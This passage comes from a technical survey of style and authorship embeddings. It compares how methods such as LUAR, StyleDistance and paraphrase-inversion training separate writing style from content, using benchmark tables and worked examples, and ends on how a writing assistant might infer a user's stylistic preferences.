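The main version was trained on comments from a million Reddit users, each with at least 100 comments. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested it by counting how often the right author appeared in the first eight search results. The rate was 65.6% on later Reddit comments, 68.9% on Amazon reviews and 41.6% on fan fiction. Versions trained on Amazon reviews and on fan fiction scored higher on their own material, at 82.5% and 50.9%, but only 23.7% and 12.1% on Reddit. The paper's main finding is that such models don't always transfer well from one kind of text to another.

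The researchers attribute Reddit's advantage to the number of its authors and the diversity of its topics. A simple comparison of word frequencies correctly identified 10.3% of authors on Reddit and over 31% in each of the other two collections, which suggests that people are harder to identify by vocabulary on Reddit. But diversity alone made almost no difference on fan fiction, where a version trained on 100,000 Reddit users scored 36.7% and one trained on as many Amazon reviewers scored 36.4%. Diversity may make additional authors more useful for training, since adding Amazon reviewers hardly improved the Amazon version.

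LUAR still learns a good deal about style. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), researchers retrained it on texts with every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb masked, nearly half of all tokens, and then tested it on ordinary texts. In most cases it found authors only slightly less well. The researchers conclude that its vectors are largely stylistic, although they expect some topical information to remain and doubt that anyone can remove all the content from a text and keep its style. Wang also reports from the same work that automatically paraphrasing the texts lowered LUAR's search scores, and that the drop grew with the number of training authors. Paraphrasing should have little effect on a network that had learned only topics, so the result fits the view that LUAR relies heavily on wording.

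### Drawing the other author from the same conversation

The simplest remedy is to change where the negatives come from. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen took 600 conversations of at least ten posts from each of 100 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums. They picked 210,000 posts as training anchors. Each anchor's negative was a post by a different person in the same conversation, and its positive was a random other post by the anchor's author. For comparison, they built two more training sets that changed only the negatives, drawing them from the same subreddit in one and from anywhere in the other. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the negatives. No author appeared in both the training and the test data.

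The table gives each network's AUC on the three kinds of test pairs. The top row is RoBERTa before any training on authors.

| Source of negatives in training | Tested on same conversation | Tested on same subreddit | Tested on any posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

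The fall from 0.79 to 0.58 described earlier leaves the uncontrolled network not far above the 0.53 of a network that had learned nothing about authors. The network trained on same-conversation negatives stays near 0.70 throughout. (These networks learned from each triple as two separate pairs. Training with the triplet loss and a margin of 0.5 gave almost the same figures, with 0.77 in place of 0.79.)

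People in the same conversation probably also write more alike, which would make those pairs harder for any network. But the controlled network loses only two hundredths on the same pairs, so this can't explain most of the fall. The controlled network might instead have learned to push texts apart because they share a topic, as the bottom row of the loss table would encourage. Wegmann and colleagues answer that such a network should do noticeably better on same-conversation pairs than on random ones, and theirs doesn't.

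More surprisingly, subreddit negatives work almost as well here as conversation negatives. The evidence for preferring conversation negatives, which match content more closely, comes from other tests, in which a network has to choose between a text in the same style and a text with the same content.

The method assumes that two posts in one conversation have roughly the same topic, but their content can still differ a lot. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the same person is very unlikely to have written both, and this can be inferred without any knowledge of style. Opinions presumably cause a similar problem, since people in a conversation often argue opposite sides and tend not to switch.

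Content can also influence training through the positive, the second text by the anchor's author. The original method chose this text at random, though later papers, including a 2026 paper co-written by Wegmann, often describe it as chosen from a different topic. In the training data, 27% of the positives came from the same conversation as the anchor and 56% from the same subreddit. A network can therefore still gain something by recognizing that two posts share a topic, if the stranger's post from the anchor's conversation is about something else.

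To see what the network had learned, Wegmann and colleagues sorted some 15,000 posts into seven groups by their vectors. Pairs of posts by the same author were in the same group 46.2% of the time, compared with about 20% for random assignment. In one group, 97% of posts had no final punctuation mark, compared with an average of 37% in the others. In another, 90% used a curly apostrophe, which almost nobody outside the group did. Both features are matters of style, but an apostrophe's shape often depends on the writer's device, so an embedding that ignores content can still pick up features of little use to a person who wants a letter written.

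Conversations are also hard to find outside social media. *AuthorMix* (2026) applies the idea to books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old works, by grouping passages into clusters that stand in for topics. It takes the positive from a different cluster than the anchor and the negative from the same cluster, so every triplet resembles the bottom row of the loss table. On fifty authors kept out of training, same-author pairs scored on average 0.82 standard deviations higher than different-author pairs. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.72. Other researchers choose negatives with a semantic embedding. Wang reports that Huertas-Tato and colleagues raised an attribution score on blogs from 0.39 to 0.45 this way. How well either method controls for content depends on how accurately a program matches the texts.

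### Synthetic sentences that differ in one feature

In *StyleDistance*, Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had a language model write matching texts instead of searching for them. They chose 40 features of style, including contractions, long words, emoji and the active voice. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences. Each pair had one sentence with the feature and a paraphrase with less of it or none. The prompts varied the topic, length, tense and type of sentence so that the examples wouldn't be too similar.

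The triplets can then be built mechanically. In one triplet for the active voice, the anchor is a sentence in which somebody "adored" a mauve leather handbag. The positive is an active sentence about rising temperatures and tropical diseases, and the negative is a passive paraphrase of the anchor, in which the handbag "was adored by me". A network that grouped sentences by topic would put the two handbag sentences together and get this triplet wrong. In half of the roughly 320,000 triplets, the negative paraphrases the anchor, as in this example. In the other half it paraphrases the positive, so that the network also learns to compare sentences with unrelated content. The training uses the triplet loss with squared distances and a margin of 0.1.

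The main version of StyleDistance mixes these triplets in equal parts with the Reddit triplets of Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen. Patel and colleagues hoped that the synthetic half would discourage the network from using content, while the natural half would supply habits missing from the list. This version reached an average AUC of 0.64 on four older sets of authorship verification problems, which is still modest but clearly better than the same-conversation embedding's 0.56.

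The method assumes that the two sentences in each pair mean the same thing and differ only in the named feature. Two checks partly support this. Graduate students agreed with the labels 92% of the time when asked which sentence had the feature, and, measured with a semantic embedding, the pairs were as similar in meaning as natural paraphrases are. But the features include humor, sarcasm, offensive language and positive sentiment, and sentiment is mostly content. From such features, the network learns to treat some content as style. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the features are not clearly separate from content.

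A fixed list also leaves out some features of style. Removing the tested features and everything related to them from the training data of a version trained only on synthetic examples lowered its score on a test that sets style against content from 0.31 to 0.18. Much of its ability to recognize formality survived, probably because formality is made up of smaller habits that remained on the list, but it lost almost all its ability to recognize contractions. The examples are also single English sentences written by GPT-4, so they can't show how a person builds a paragraph or which of the forty habits tend to go together in one writer.

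### Rebuilding a text from its paraphrase

A paraphrase keeps the meaning of a text but changes its wording, so the information needed to recover the original from it should be style. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) built a training method on this idea in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*. They wanted an embedding that could recognise machine-written text and be trained without author names.

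Take the commuter's message from earlier, "train's late again, start without me". A language model might paraphrase it as "The train is delayed once more, so please begin without me." The method then works as follows:

1. A style encoder turns the original message into a style vector.
2. A semantic encoder, which training leaves unchanged, turns the original into a meaning vector.
3. A small language model receives both vectors and the paraphrase, and tries to reproduce the original word for word.
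4. Training adjusts the style encoder and the language model to make the original more probable.

The paraphrase and the meaning vector already supply the late train and the request to start, but not the missing capital letter, the contraction, or the preference for "late" over "delayed". The style vector can lower the error most by encoding those features.

Keeping the semantic encoder fixed matters because it could otherwise learn to encode some of the style. When Rivera Soto and colleagues let it change, the score for detecting machine-written text from five examples fell from 96 to 91 out of 100. Replacing the model that wrote the paraphrases changed the score by at most three points. These results show that the design helps with detection, but they don't directly show that the style vector is free of content.

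The training data consisted of 16 posts from each of 63,184 Reddit users. Author names helped to select a varied set of people but were not used in training. The resulting embedding still achieved an average AUC of 0.74 on authorship verification problems from five years of contests. LUAR, which learned from a million named authors, scored 0.78; StyleDistance scored 0.73 and the same-conversation embedding 0.70. This score of 0.74 is good evidence that personal habits make up a fair part of what paraphrasing removes.

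This method assumes that the paraphrase and the meaning vector together contain all of the content. If they lose some, training pushes the style vector to carry it. Suppose the commuter writes to complain about "the 18:10" and the paraphrase calls it "the evening train". Unless the meaning vector preserves the time, the style vector can improve the reconstruction by storing it, even though the time isn't part of the commuter's style. Rivera Soto and colleagues concede that the choice of semantic encoder determines what counts as style.

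The method can also make the opposite error and leave features of style out of the style vector. Training doesn't reward the vector for encoding features that survive paraphrasing, because the language model can copy them from the paraphrase. Charles Moore's habit of arguing by anecdote would survive, since a faithful paraphrase of an anecdote is still an anecdote. The method therefore treats such habits, which are one of the disputed cases, as content. Whether that is right depends on whether the goal is to recognise Moore's writing or to write a memo about parking for him.

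### Separate encoders for style and content

The methods described so far each produce a single style vector designed to exclude content. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate vector for content. Training begins with ordinary contrastive learning on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. The negatives are texts by other people that share many words with the anchor.

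The next stage is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and learns by rebuilding the input from them. Here a style encoder and a content encoder each process the whole document. Each produces an average and a spread for every number in its vector, and the system draws the actual vector at random from that range. A language model then rebuilds the document from the two vectors. The loss has four parts:

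loss = reconstruction error + β₁ × K(style) + β₂ × K(content) + λ × discriminator error

K limits how much information a vector can carry by growing as the vector's distribution departs from a standard bell curve. The weights β₁, β₂ and λ set the balance between the parts.

The same language model also serves as the discriminator. Given two style vectors, it predicts whether one person wrote both texts and explains its prediction in words. Given two content vectors, it predicts and explains whether the texts are about similar things. To make the task difficult, the training pairs are either texts by one author on different topics or texts by different authors on similar topics. A larger language model wrote the explanations that the discriminator learns to produce, citing evidence from the texts. This stage used 132,000 pairs from 12,000 authors.

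Man and colleagues assume that the style and content vectors are independent given the document. This only means that, once the document is fixed, the random part of one vector gives no information about the random part of the other. Two encoders that both recorded the document's topic would still meet this condition. The discriminator only partly solves this problem. Its error falls when the style vectors reveal authorship and when the content vectors reveal topic, but no part of the published loss directly penalises a style vector for revealing the topic. The limit on information and the difficult pairs discourage this only indirectly. Those pairs depend on a semantic embedding and a division of the documents into a thousand topics, which is coarse for a collection of that size.

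Still, separating style from content helps find authors. The test collection covers five kinds of online writing, from board-game reviews to instructions for making things. The table shows how often the right author appeared among the first eight results, averaged over the five kinds.

| Version of the system | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.2 |
| Without the discriminator | 66.0 |
| Discriminator gives decisions without explanations | 65.4 |
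| One encoder in place of two | 58.3 |
| Contrastive training only | 52.7 |

Using two encoders produced the largest single gain. The discriminator improved the success rate only in the version that explains its decisions, probably because a written explanation contains much more information than a yes or no and comes from a model that had access to the actual texts. The explanations are not a reliable account of what the style vector contains, because a model can produce a fluent reason for a decision made on other grounds. Man and colleagues warn that the explanations may not always match human intuition. The success rates don't establish that the style vector ignores content either, since a vector that still carried some topic information could help find authors who usually write about the same subjects.

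### What is lost by ignoring content

Controlling content seems to make an embedding worse at finding authors under ordinary conditions. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on a large collection of style tasks. In searches for texts by the same author, a version of LUAR scored 77.6 out of 100, StyleDistance 49.6 and the same-conversation embedding 45.9. On one set of verification problems where topic could help, LUAR's AUC was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the same-conversation embedding and 0.76 for StyleDistance. On the hardest problems, where topic was no help, the same-conversation embedding did best at 0.66, followed by StyleDistance at 0.62 and LUAR at 0.61.

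Content control is unlikely to be the only reason for the gap in the searches. LUAR was also trained on about five times as many authors as the same-conversation embedding, and on collections of comments instead of single posts.

How a system compares texts can matter just as much. Wang describes an experiment in which Kulumba and colleagues trained the same network twice with the same data and loss. One version averaged each text into a single vector, and the other compared texts piece by piece. The first scored 0.12 and the second 0.50 on how many of the matching texts appeared in the top twenty results. The scoring rule made the difference, since the stylistic information was present in both versions. Simple classifiers could read word length, punctuation and function-word frequencies equally well from either one, and even from a network that had never learned about authors.

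The lower search scores are a drawback for an investigator looking for somebody's second account, because a person's interests are legitimate evidence of who they are. The lower scores matter much less for an assistant writing the drama critic's letter to the bank, because her interest in the theater is irrelevant to that letter.

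## Testing how much content a style measure still reads

A search score can't show whether a program found the drama critic's letter by her short sentences or by the word "matinee", because both point to her. To separate the two, researchers need texts in which style and content lead to different answers. They can then calculate the score of a topic-reader, a hypothetical program that recognises subjects perfectly but uses no information about style. On several of these tests, a topic-reader would do far worse than random guessing, so even a score near the guessing level can mean that a program relies partly on style.

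### Swapping the authors' subjects

Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, studied pairs of writers from a fan fiction site, where people publish new stories about existing characters. Both writers in a pair had written about the same two fandoms, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 passages of about 500 words from one writer's Harry Potter stories and 200 from the other's Star Wars stories, then tested it on new passages by the same two people. In the normal test, each writer's passages came from the same fandom as in training, and in the swapped test they came from the other fandom.

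Only the pairing of writer and fandom changes between the two tests. A program that relied only on topic would score 100% on the normal test and 0% on the swapped one, because it would attribute every Star Wars passage to the person whose Star Wars stories it had been given earlier. A program that relied only on habitual style would score about the same on both, and guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages over at least ten such problems.

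| Features and classifier | Normal (%) | Swapped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Character trigrams, naive Bayes | 100 | 44.6 |
| Character trigrams, random forest | 97.4 | 50.6 |
| Character trigrams, support vector machine | 98.9 | 67.4 |
| The same, with a mask that keeps the last two letters of a word | 98.8 | 69.0 |
| The same, with a mask that keeps only the length of a word | 97.2 | 90.1 |

Naive Bayes would have won an ordinary study with a perfect score, but here it fell to 44.6%. The trigrams alone can't explain the drop, because a support vector machine still scored 67.4% with the same trigrams. Naive Bayes probably depends especially heavily on names because it treats every trigram as separate evidence, so a single "Hermione" counts as six clues. Its average was near 50%, but swapped scores varied widely from one problem to the next, which suggests that it followed the writer's habits in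 some pairs and the fandom in others rather than guessing.

The asterisk mask described earlier, which keeps only each word's length, cut the support vector machine's loss from 31.5 points to 7.1. Keeping the last two letters of each word undid nearly all of that benefit, presumably because the endings of a few names are enough to identify a fandom.

Trigrams can still identify writers on a new subject if the writers' subjects don't distinguish them in the training data. When both writers had covered both fandoms equally in training and the test passages came from a third fandom, naive Bayes got 91.7% right and the support vector machine 92.6%. The classifier risks learning subject instead of style when each person in the collection writes about a different subject, as the users of a writing assistant usually do.

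A few exceptions in the training data can reduce the problem. Bischoff and colleagues repeated the swap after training on 600 passages from each writer's main fandom and ten from the other. The support vector machine scored 83.9% on the swapped test, although it also had three times as much training text. Naive Bayes stayed near 50%.

The ten exceptions also allowed the researchers to train a neural network to keep the fandom out of its style vector. One part of the network predicts the fandom from the vector, and training adjusts the vector so that this prediction fails. The network scored 90.8% on the normal test and 86.9% on the swapped one. In a separate check, the researchers trained a new classifier to identify the fandom from vectors that a network trained this way had produced for writers and fandoms absent from its training data. The classifier was right about half the time, which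 is the rate expected from guessing. Masking, a much simpler method, did at least as well on the swapped test, scoring 94.1%.

The swap is unusually harsh in fan fiction because every fandom has its own names and places. Fandoms can also differ in genre. Wang quotes the organisers of a series of authorship contests, who describe a fandom as "a mixture of topic and literary genre."

### Separating topic errors from other errors

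With only two writers, every wrong answer names the other one, whether the program followed the topic or couldn't tell the writers apart. The topic confusion task, described earlier, distinguishes these two causes by swapping topics between two groups of writers. Altakrori and colleagues used twelve *Guardian* writers in two groups of six and repeated the test with 100 arrangements of writers and topics. A program that followed only the topic would place every article in the wrong group. A program that guessed at random would name the right writer 8.3% of the time, a wrong writer in the right group 41.7% of the time and someone in the wrong group 50% of the time.

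The last column of the table gives accuracy on an ordinary test in which the training articles simply don't include the test topic.

| Features | Right writer (%) | Wrong writer, right group (%) | Wrong group (%) | Ordinary new-topic accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed style features | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 61.2 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 71.0 |
| Character strings | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 77.3 |
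| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 77.7 |
| Word sequences with both kinds of style feature | 80.3 | 7.1 | 12.6 | 83.3 |
| BERT, one language model per writer | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 | 71.1 |

The classifier makes almost the same number of errors with hand-designed features as with word sequences here, but for different reasons. With hand-designed features, about 57% of the errors fall in the wrong group, close to the 55% that guessing would produce, so topic has little to do with them. These features don't distinguish writers very well. With word sequences, 79% of the errors fall in the wrong group, which means the swap misled the classifier.

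Part-of-speech sequences and BERT, a neural network pretrained on general text, both score about 71% on the ordinary test. But in the topic confusion task, BERT puts 39.6% of the articles in the wrong group, compared with 16.6% for part-of-speech sequences. BERT did worse despite having an advantage, since this version could use the test articles, without their authors' names, to adjust its scores.

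The same breakdown gives the best evidence that masking removes confusion about topic. Masking reduced wrong-group errors from 23.2% to 13.8% for character strings and from 29.6% to 15.3% for words. Errors within the right group stayed at 6.8% and 7.9%, respectively. Those errors should have risen if the masks had hidden much of what distinguishes one columnist from another.

### Topics that leak into a "cross-topic" test

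Most researchers keep the test topics out of the training data rather than swapping anything, and assume that a program can then no longer benefit from topic. This assumption depends on the topic labels. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that a standard fan fiction collection counts "Star Wars" and "Star Wars: The Clone Wars" as different topics. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the test topic isn't really new, a problem they call topic leakage.

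To find out how much content matters, the researchers built a program that uses only content words. They masked the most common words, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" became "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden" with asterisks between them. The program judges whether two texts have the same author by the cosine similarity of their remaining words. If a test depended only on function words and punctuation, the program's AUC should be near 0.5.

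On random selections of 70 fandoms, with no fandom in both training and test, the program had an average AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.964 for LUAR trained on the same data and 0.977 for the best of the five programs. Content words can reveal an author as well as a topic, as with the critics who write "slow" or "ponderous", so the program doesn't measure topic alone. Still, it comes so close to LUAR on this benchmark that LUAR's score doesn't establish that LUAR recognises style. Wang reports that all twelve verification methods Halvani and colleagues tested under a mismatch of topics performed near chance.

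Sawatphol and colleagues propose to rebuild such collections from topics that have little in common. Their method works as follows:

1. A semantic embedding turns each text into a vector, and the average over a topic's texts represents the topic.
2. The selection starts with the topic that is on average least similar to all the others.
3. Each remaining topic receives a leakage score, which is its average similarity to the topics already selected multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them.
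4. The topic with the lowest score joins the selection, and the scoring starts again until the selection is large enough. The unused topics drop out of the collection.

Step 3 keeps out near-duplicates by multiplying a candidate's average similarity to the fandoms already selected by its highest similarity to any one of them. Suppose two fandoms are already selected. A candidate with similarities of 0.80 and 0.80 scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Another, with similarities of 0.60 and 0.95, has a lower average of 0.775 but scores 0.775 × 0.95 = 0.74. The method prefers the first candidate because its score is lower.

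Rebuilding the collection made the topics more distinct. In the random selections, the most similar training and test topics were *X-Men: Evolution* and *X-Men: The Movie*, with a similarity of 0.971. In the rebuilt collection, they were *Girl Meets World* and *One Tree Hill*, at 0.872. The ranking of the five programs also became somewhat more consistent across splits, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.86 to 0.92.

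But the AUC of the content-word program fell only from 0.961 to 0.950. One probable reason is that the program compares the two texts in a test pair with each other. If two stories by one person are more alike in subject than stories by two strangers, shared content words will identify the author even when the program wasn't trained on that subject. Preventing this requires controlling for subject within each pair, as Wegmann and colleagues do when they take the other author's text from the same conversation. Keeping training topics out of the test set can't prevent it.

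Sawatphol and colleagues also suggest using the two kinds of collection to test whether other programs depend on topic, since a program that does should drop more in score on the rebuilt one. Averaged over several measures, the content-word program's score dropped by 0.022 and the character-string program's by only 0.001. However, a neural system that had led a 2021 contest dropped by 0.023, and its scores varied from split to split by more than twice that amount, so a small drop is weak evidence about any one program.

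### Choosing between the same style and the same content

The tests so far use authorship as a stand-in for style. Wegmann and colleagues devised one that doesn't need authors, called STEL-or-Content. A program receives an anchor text and has to say which of two other texts is closer to it. One has the anchor's style and different content, and the other is a paraphrase of the anchor in a different style. With the commuter's message as the anchor, an item might look like this:

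| Text | Style | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor: "train's late again, start without me" | Informal | |
| A: "The train is delayed once more, so please begin without me." | Formal | Same as anchor |
| B: "cant find my charger, did u take it" | Informal | Different |

B is the right answer, so an embedding that gives A a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the anchor and B one of 0.58 gets the item wrong. A measure that tracked only topic would rank A higher every time and score 0, while guessing would score 0.5.

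The items come from STEL, an earlier test in which content doesn't help. The program receives an informal and a formal version of each of two sentences and has to match the versions by style. The table compares results on the two tests for RoBERTa and for the triplet-loss versions of the three embeddings described earlier, which differ only in where the other author's text came from.

| Source of the other author's text | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
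|---|---|---|
| No training on authors | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Anywhere | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Same subreddit | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.42 |

RoBERTa matches texts almost entirely by content when style and content conflict, although it is the best of the four at matching styles when they don't. It therefore encodes plenty of style but gives content much more weight. Content control left the ability to match styles at 0.71 and changed only how the embedding handles conflicts between style and content. Conversations have a clear advantage over subreddits here, though it hardly showed in the authorship tests.

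The best score, 0.42, is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the embedding is still useful. A measure that responded only to topic would score 0, so 0.42 means that style outweighed the shared content of a close paraphrase in about two items out of five. A high score could also mislead, because an embedding could get one by placing texts with the same content far apart. Wegmann and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside others, such as STEL, which an embedding couldn't raise that way.

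The average of 0.42 also combines very different scores for different kinds of style. The same-conversation embedding scored 0.69 on formality, 0.24 on simple versus complex wording, 0.04 on contractions and 0.03 on spellings that replace letters with digits. Formality involves many small choices, while the contraction items test only one. For example, the anchor might be "It's raining, so take the bus," the paraphrase "It is raining, so take the bus," and the answer scored as correct "That's why nobody on the committee has replied to any of us." The last sentence shares a contraction with the anchor, but the paraphrase shares its length, comma and command. An embedding that ignored content could choose the paraphrase on style alone. Wegmann and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that their method doesn't guarantee that the text with the intended style is closer to the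 anchor in overall style.

### Removing the content or the wording

Another approach is to alter the texts and measure how much worse a program performs. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* does this with LUAR in two ways, masking content words in training to remove content and paraphrasing the texts in the searches to change their style.

The masking results, reported earlier, show that LUAR can find authors nearly as well after training without most content words. A version trained on fan fiction with only the proper nouns masked even beat the unmasked version on fan fiction, Reddit and Amazon. About 35% of the nouns in the fan fiction were proper nouns, compared with 20% to 22% elsewhere, so the names had probably kept the network from learning more useful patterns in how authors write. But these experiments can't show what the ordinary version relies on,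 because it was trained with all the words.

Paraphrasing gives more direct evidence about the ordinary version. Each search started from 16 consecutive comments, reviews or paragraphs by one person. An automatic paraphraser rewrote them sentence by sentence, and the researchers kept the eight paraphrases that best preserved the meaning. They compared searches from these paraphrases with searches from the eight originals, and left the texts to be found unchanged. A measure that relies only on topic should score the same in both cases.

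The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the right author in the results. It is 1 if the right author always comes first and 0.5 if always second. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches with SBERT, the semantic embedding.

| Collection | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | SBERT, original | SBERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |
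| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |

Paraphrasing cut LUAR's score by about nine tenths on Reddit and Amazon. LUAR started with a higher score than SBERT, so its score after paraphrasing is more informative than the size of the drop. On the paraphrased Amazon reviews, SBERT could still identify some reviewers by the products they reviewed, but LUAR scored lower than SBERT. If LUAR had relied heavily on the products, it should have scored at least as high as SBERT.

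Poor paraphrases could also have caused the drop by changing the content. The researchers checked whether the drop was larger for searches whose meaning had changed more, and found almost no relation. It is harder to rule out that the paraphraser's own style pushed the texts toward the wrong authors, so LUAR may depend less on wording than the results suggest. The results still rule out the idea that LUAR mainly recognises subject matter.

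Liu and colleagues alter the training data instead. Their Bible experiment, described earlier, controls how well content predicts style before the network learns anything, using the quantity

α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here S is the translation a text comes from and C is the passage it translates. H(S) is the uncertainty about the translation before one knows the passage, and I(C; S) is how much of that uncertainty the passage removes. Suppose two translations each supply ten passages, four of which they share. H(S) is one bit because the two translations are equally likely. Knowing the passage identifies the translation for the 12 unshared texts out of 20 and leaves both translations equally likely for the other eight. It therefore removes 0.6 bits on average, and α is 0.4. α ranges from 0, when the passage always identifies the translation, to 1, when it provides no information about it.

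The fall from 94.9% to 55.3% reported earlier came from training the classifier at α = 0 and testing it at α = 1. A classifier that relied only on topic would have fallen from near 100% to 50%. No test passage appeared in the training data, so the classifier must have learned something about broad subject matter. Liu and colleagues assigned the unshared passages to the translations in order, so each translation presumably got its own stretch of the Bible.

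Accuracy doesn't fall as close to chance when there are more translations. With five, the same kind of classifier fell from 96.0% to 52.1%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing, so it had learned a good deal of style as well as content. This is probably because the two translations in the original comparison are hard to tell apart by wording, while some of the added ones are more distinctive. A network may rely most on content when the differences in style are faint, as they often are between two colleagues' emails.

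The projection test described earlier also found steadily less content in the trained classifiers as α rose. This held, at slightly lower rates, for translations the classifiers were not trained on.

The measure α has a serious limitation outside parallel texts because it treats two passages as either identical or entirely different. Two accounts of the same battle count as having nothing in common, and nearly all ordinary correspondence would have an α of 0, even if every letter were about the same event.

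### Why recognising authors and ignoring content pull apart

Rivera Soto and colleagues combine many of these tests in STEB, the *Style Text Embedding Benchmark*, which supplied the search scores given earlier. It has 96 datasets in seven languages. Its content-independence measure extends STEL-or-Content to eleven datasets. Some items have more than two texts to put in order, so guessing would score below 50 and the figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.42. The table shows this measure beside the score for finding authors, both out of 100.

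| Model | Finding authors | Content-independence |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 77.6 | 10.6 |
| StyleDistance | 49.6 | 44.2 |
| Same-conversation embedding | 45.9 | 32.3 |
| Function-word counts | 43.1 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 35.2 | 24.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 28.8 | 29.1 |

LUAR is the best of all 40 models at finding authors but among the weaker style embeddings on content-independence. The main reason, as with the two film critics earlier, is that a person's usual subjects are also evidence of authorship. Suppose an unsigned letter is about a new play, and a drama critic is three times as likely as a financial columnist to use its wording and ten times as likely to write about its subject. If the two kinds of evidence are independent and both writers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the critic wrote it are 30 to 1, or 97%. A program that ignores the subject gives odds of only 3 to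 1, or 75%. If the critic instead writes a letter to her bank, whose subject is ten times as likely to come from the columnist, the program that uses both kinds of evidence gives her odds of 3 to 10, or 23%, while the one that ignores the subject still gives her 75%.

The benchmark's verification tests follow this pattern. On the easiest problems, where topic helps, the semantic embedding Jina Embeddings v3 has an AUC of 0.89, slightly above LUAR's 0.87. On the hardest problems, where the same-conversation embedding does best, Jina's AUC is 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

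However, content-independence scores need careful interpretation. Function-word counts contain no nouns that could name a subject, yet they score 9.5, lower than LUAR's 10.6. They probably fail because a close paraphrase keeps many of the anchor's small words, which is also why the contraction items are so hard. Conversely, GPT-2 XL, an old language model never trained as an embedding, scores 29.1 although its AUC for recognising authors is only 0.53. An embedding that barely registers either style or content won't favour the paraphrase as strongly as a good embedding would. LUAR's score shows that its similarity scores favour a paraphrase over a shared feature of style, but not that LUAR mainly encodes content, which would be hard to reconcile with its collapse under paraphrasing.

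StyleDistance beats the same-conversation embedding on both columns of the table, so better training can improve either content-independence or the ability to find authors without sacrificing the other. Part of its lead in content-independence comes from training on data related to two of the eleven datasets. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that without the overlapping data, this lead shrinks from about 12 points to about two. The overlap doesn't affect its advantage in finding authors.

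The way results are combined can also change the ranking. Rivera Soto and colleagues calculate two overall scores. The first uses the tasks that researchers commonly use, which include many authorship datasets. On this score, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the best general semantic embeddings, gets 34.72, below plain function-word counts at 36.47. The second follows a definition of style and gives content-independence a third of the weight. Here Qwen3-Embedding-8B is ahead, with 38.85 to 37.68 for function words. LUAR narrowly leads all the models on the first score with 50.8 but falls to 43.6 on the second, where StyleDistance leads with 56.1. The handling of long texts can change the ranking too. In a comparison on other languages, one embedding came first when the researchers cut every text to a fixed length, but two others overtook it when the researchers divided the texts into pieces and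 averaged the vectors.

Recognising individuals can also conflict with recognising broader kinds of style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* compared versions of LUAR trained on about 100,000, one million and five million Reddit users. Training on more users made LUAR better at finding authors but worse at grouping texts into categories such as tweets, poetry and transcribed speech. The researchers attribute this to the network learning more fine distinctions between authors, which separate people whose writing belongs to the same broad category. For example, a network that has learned to tell two informal writers apart is less likely to place them close together for being informal.

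## From how a person writes to how that person wants text written

A program that recognises the drama critic by her short sentences has learned one of her habits, but a writing assistant has to follow her preferences, which may be different. For example, she may leave the greeting off her emails because she is always in a hurry, and be glad when an assistant adds one.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) offers some evidence that people accept text that differs from how they usually write. In an essay-writing experiment, participants who relied heavily on a language model felt their essays were much less in their own voice, compared with participants who had no model, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Saved effort doesn't seem to explain this, because both groups reported similar difficulty in writing. Satisfaction covers more than style, so some of the heavy users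 may have disliked the voice but liked the arguments.

### Four kinds of evidence

A system can look for a person's preferences in their own texts, their edits to drafts, their choices between two answers, and their explicit instructions. Content affects each of these differently.

One advantage of a person's own texts is that no draft influenced them. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) introduces PROSE, a method that uses a language model to turn such samples into a written description of the user's preferences. But the samples show habits, which may not be preferences, and only on subjects the person wrote about. If the critic's reviews are full of vivid adjectives, the description could list these as a preference, and a model following it could then use them in her letter to the bank.

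Edits show what a person disliked enough to change. But a single edit may correct a date, add a fact and delete an exclamation mark, and only the deletion concerns style. Edits also depend on the draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people supplied notes for a text such as an apology letter and then edited a model's draft to suit their own style. Drafts based on one person's notes were no more alike in style than drafts based on different people's notes. Everyone therefore started from the model's default style, and their edits show which parts of it they disliked.

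A person's choices between two answers are easy to collect, but the answers usually differ in accuracy as well as style. Someone who picks the correct answer three times may seem to like bullet points if those answers happened to use them.

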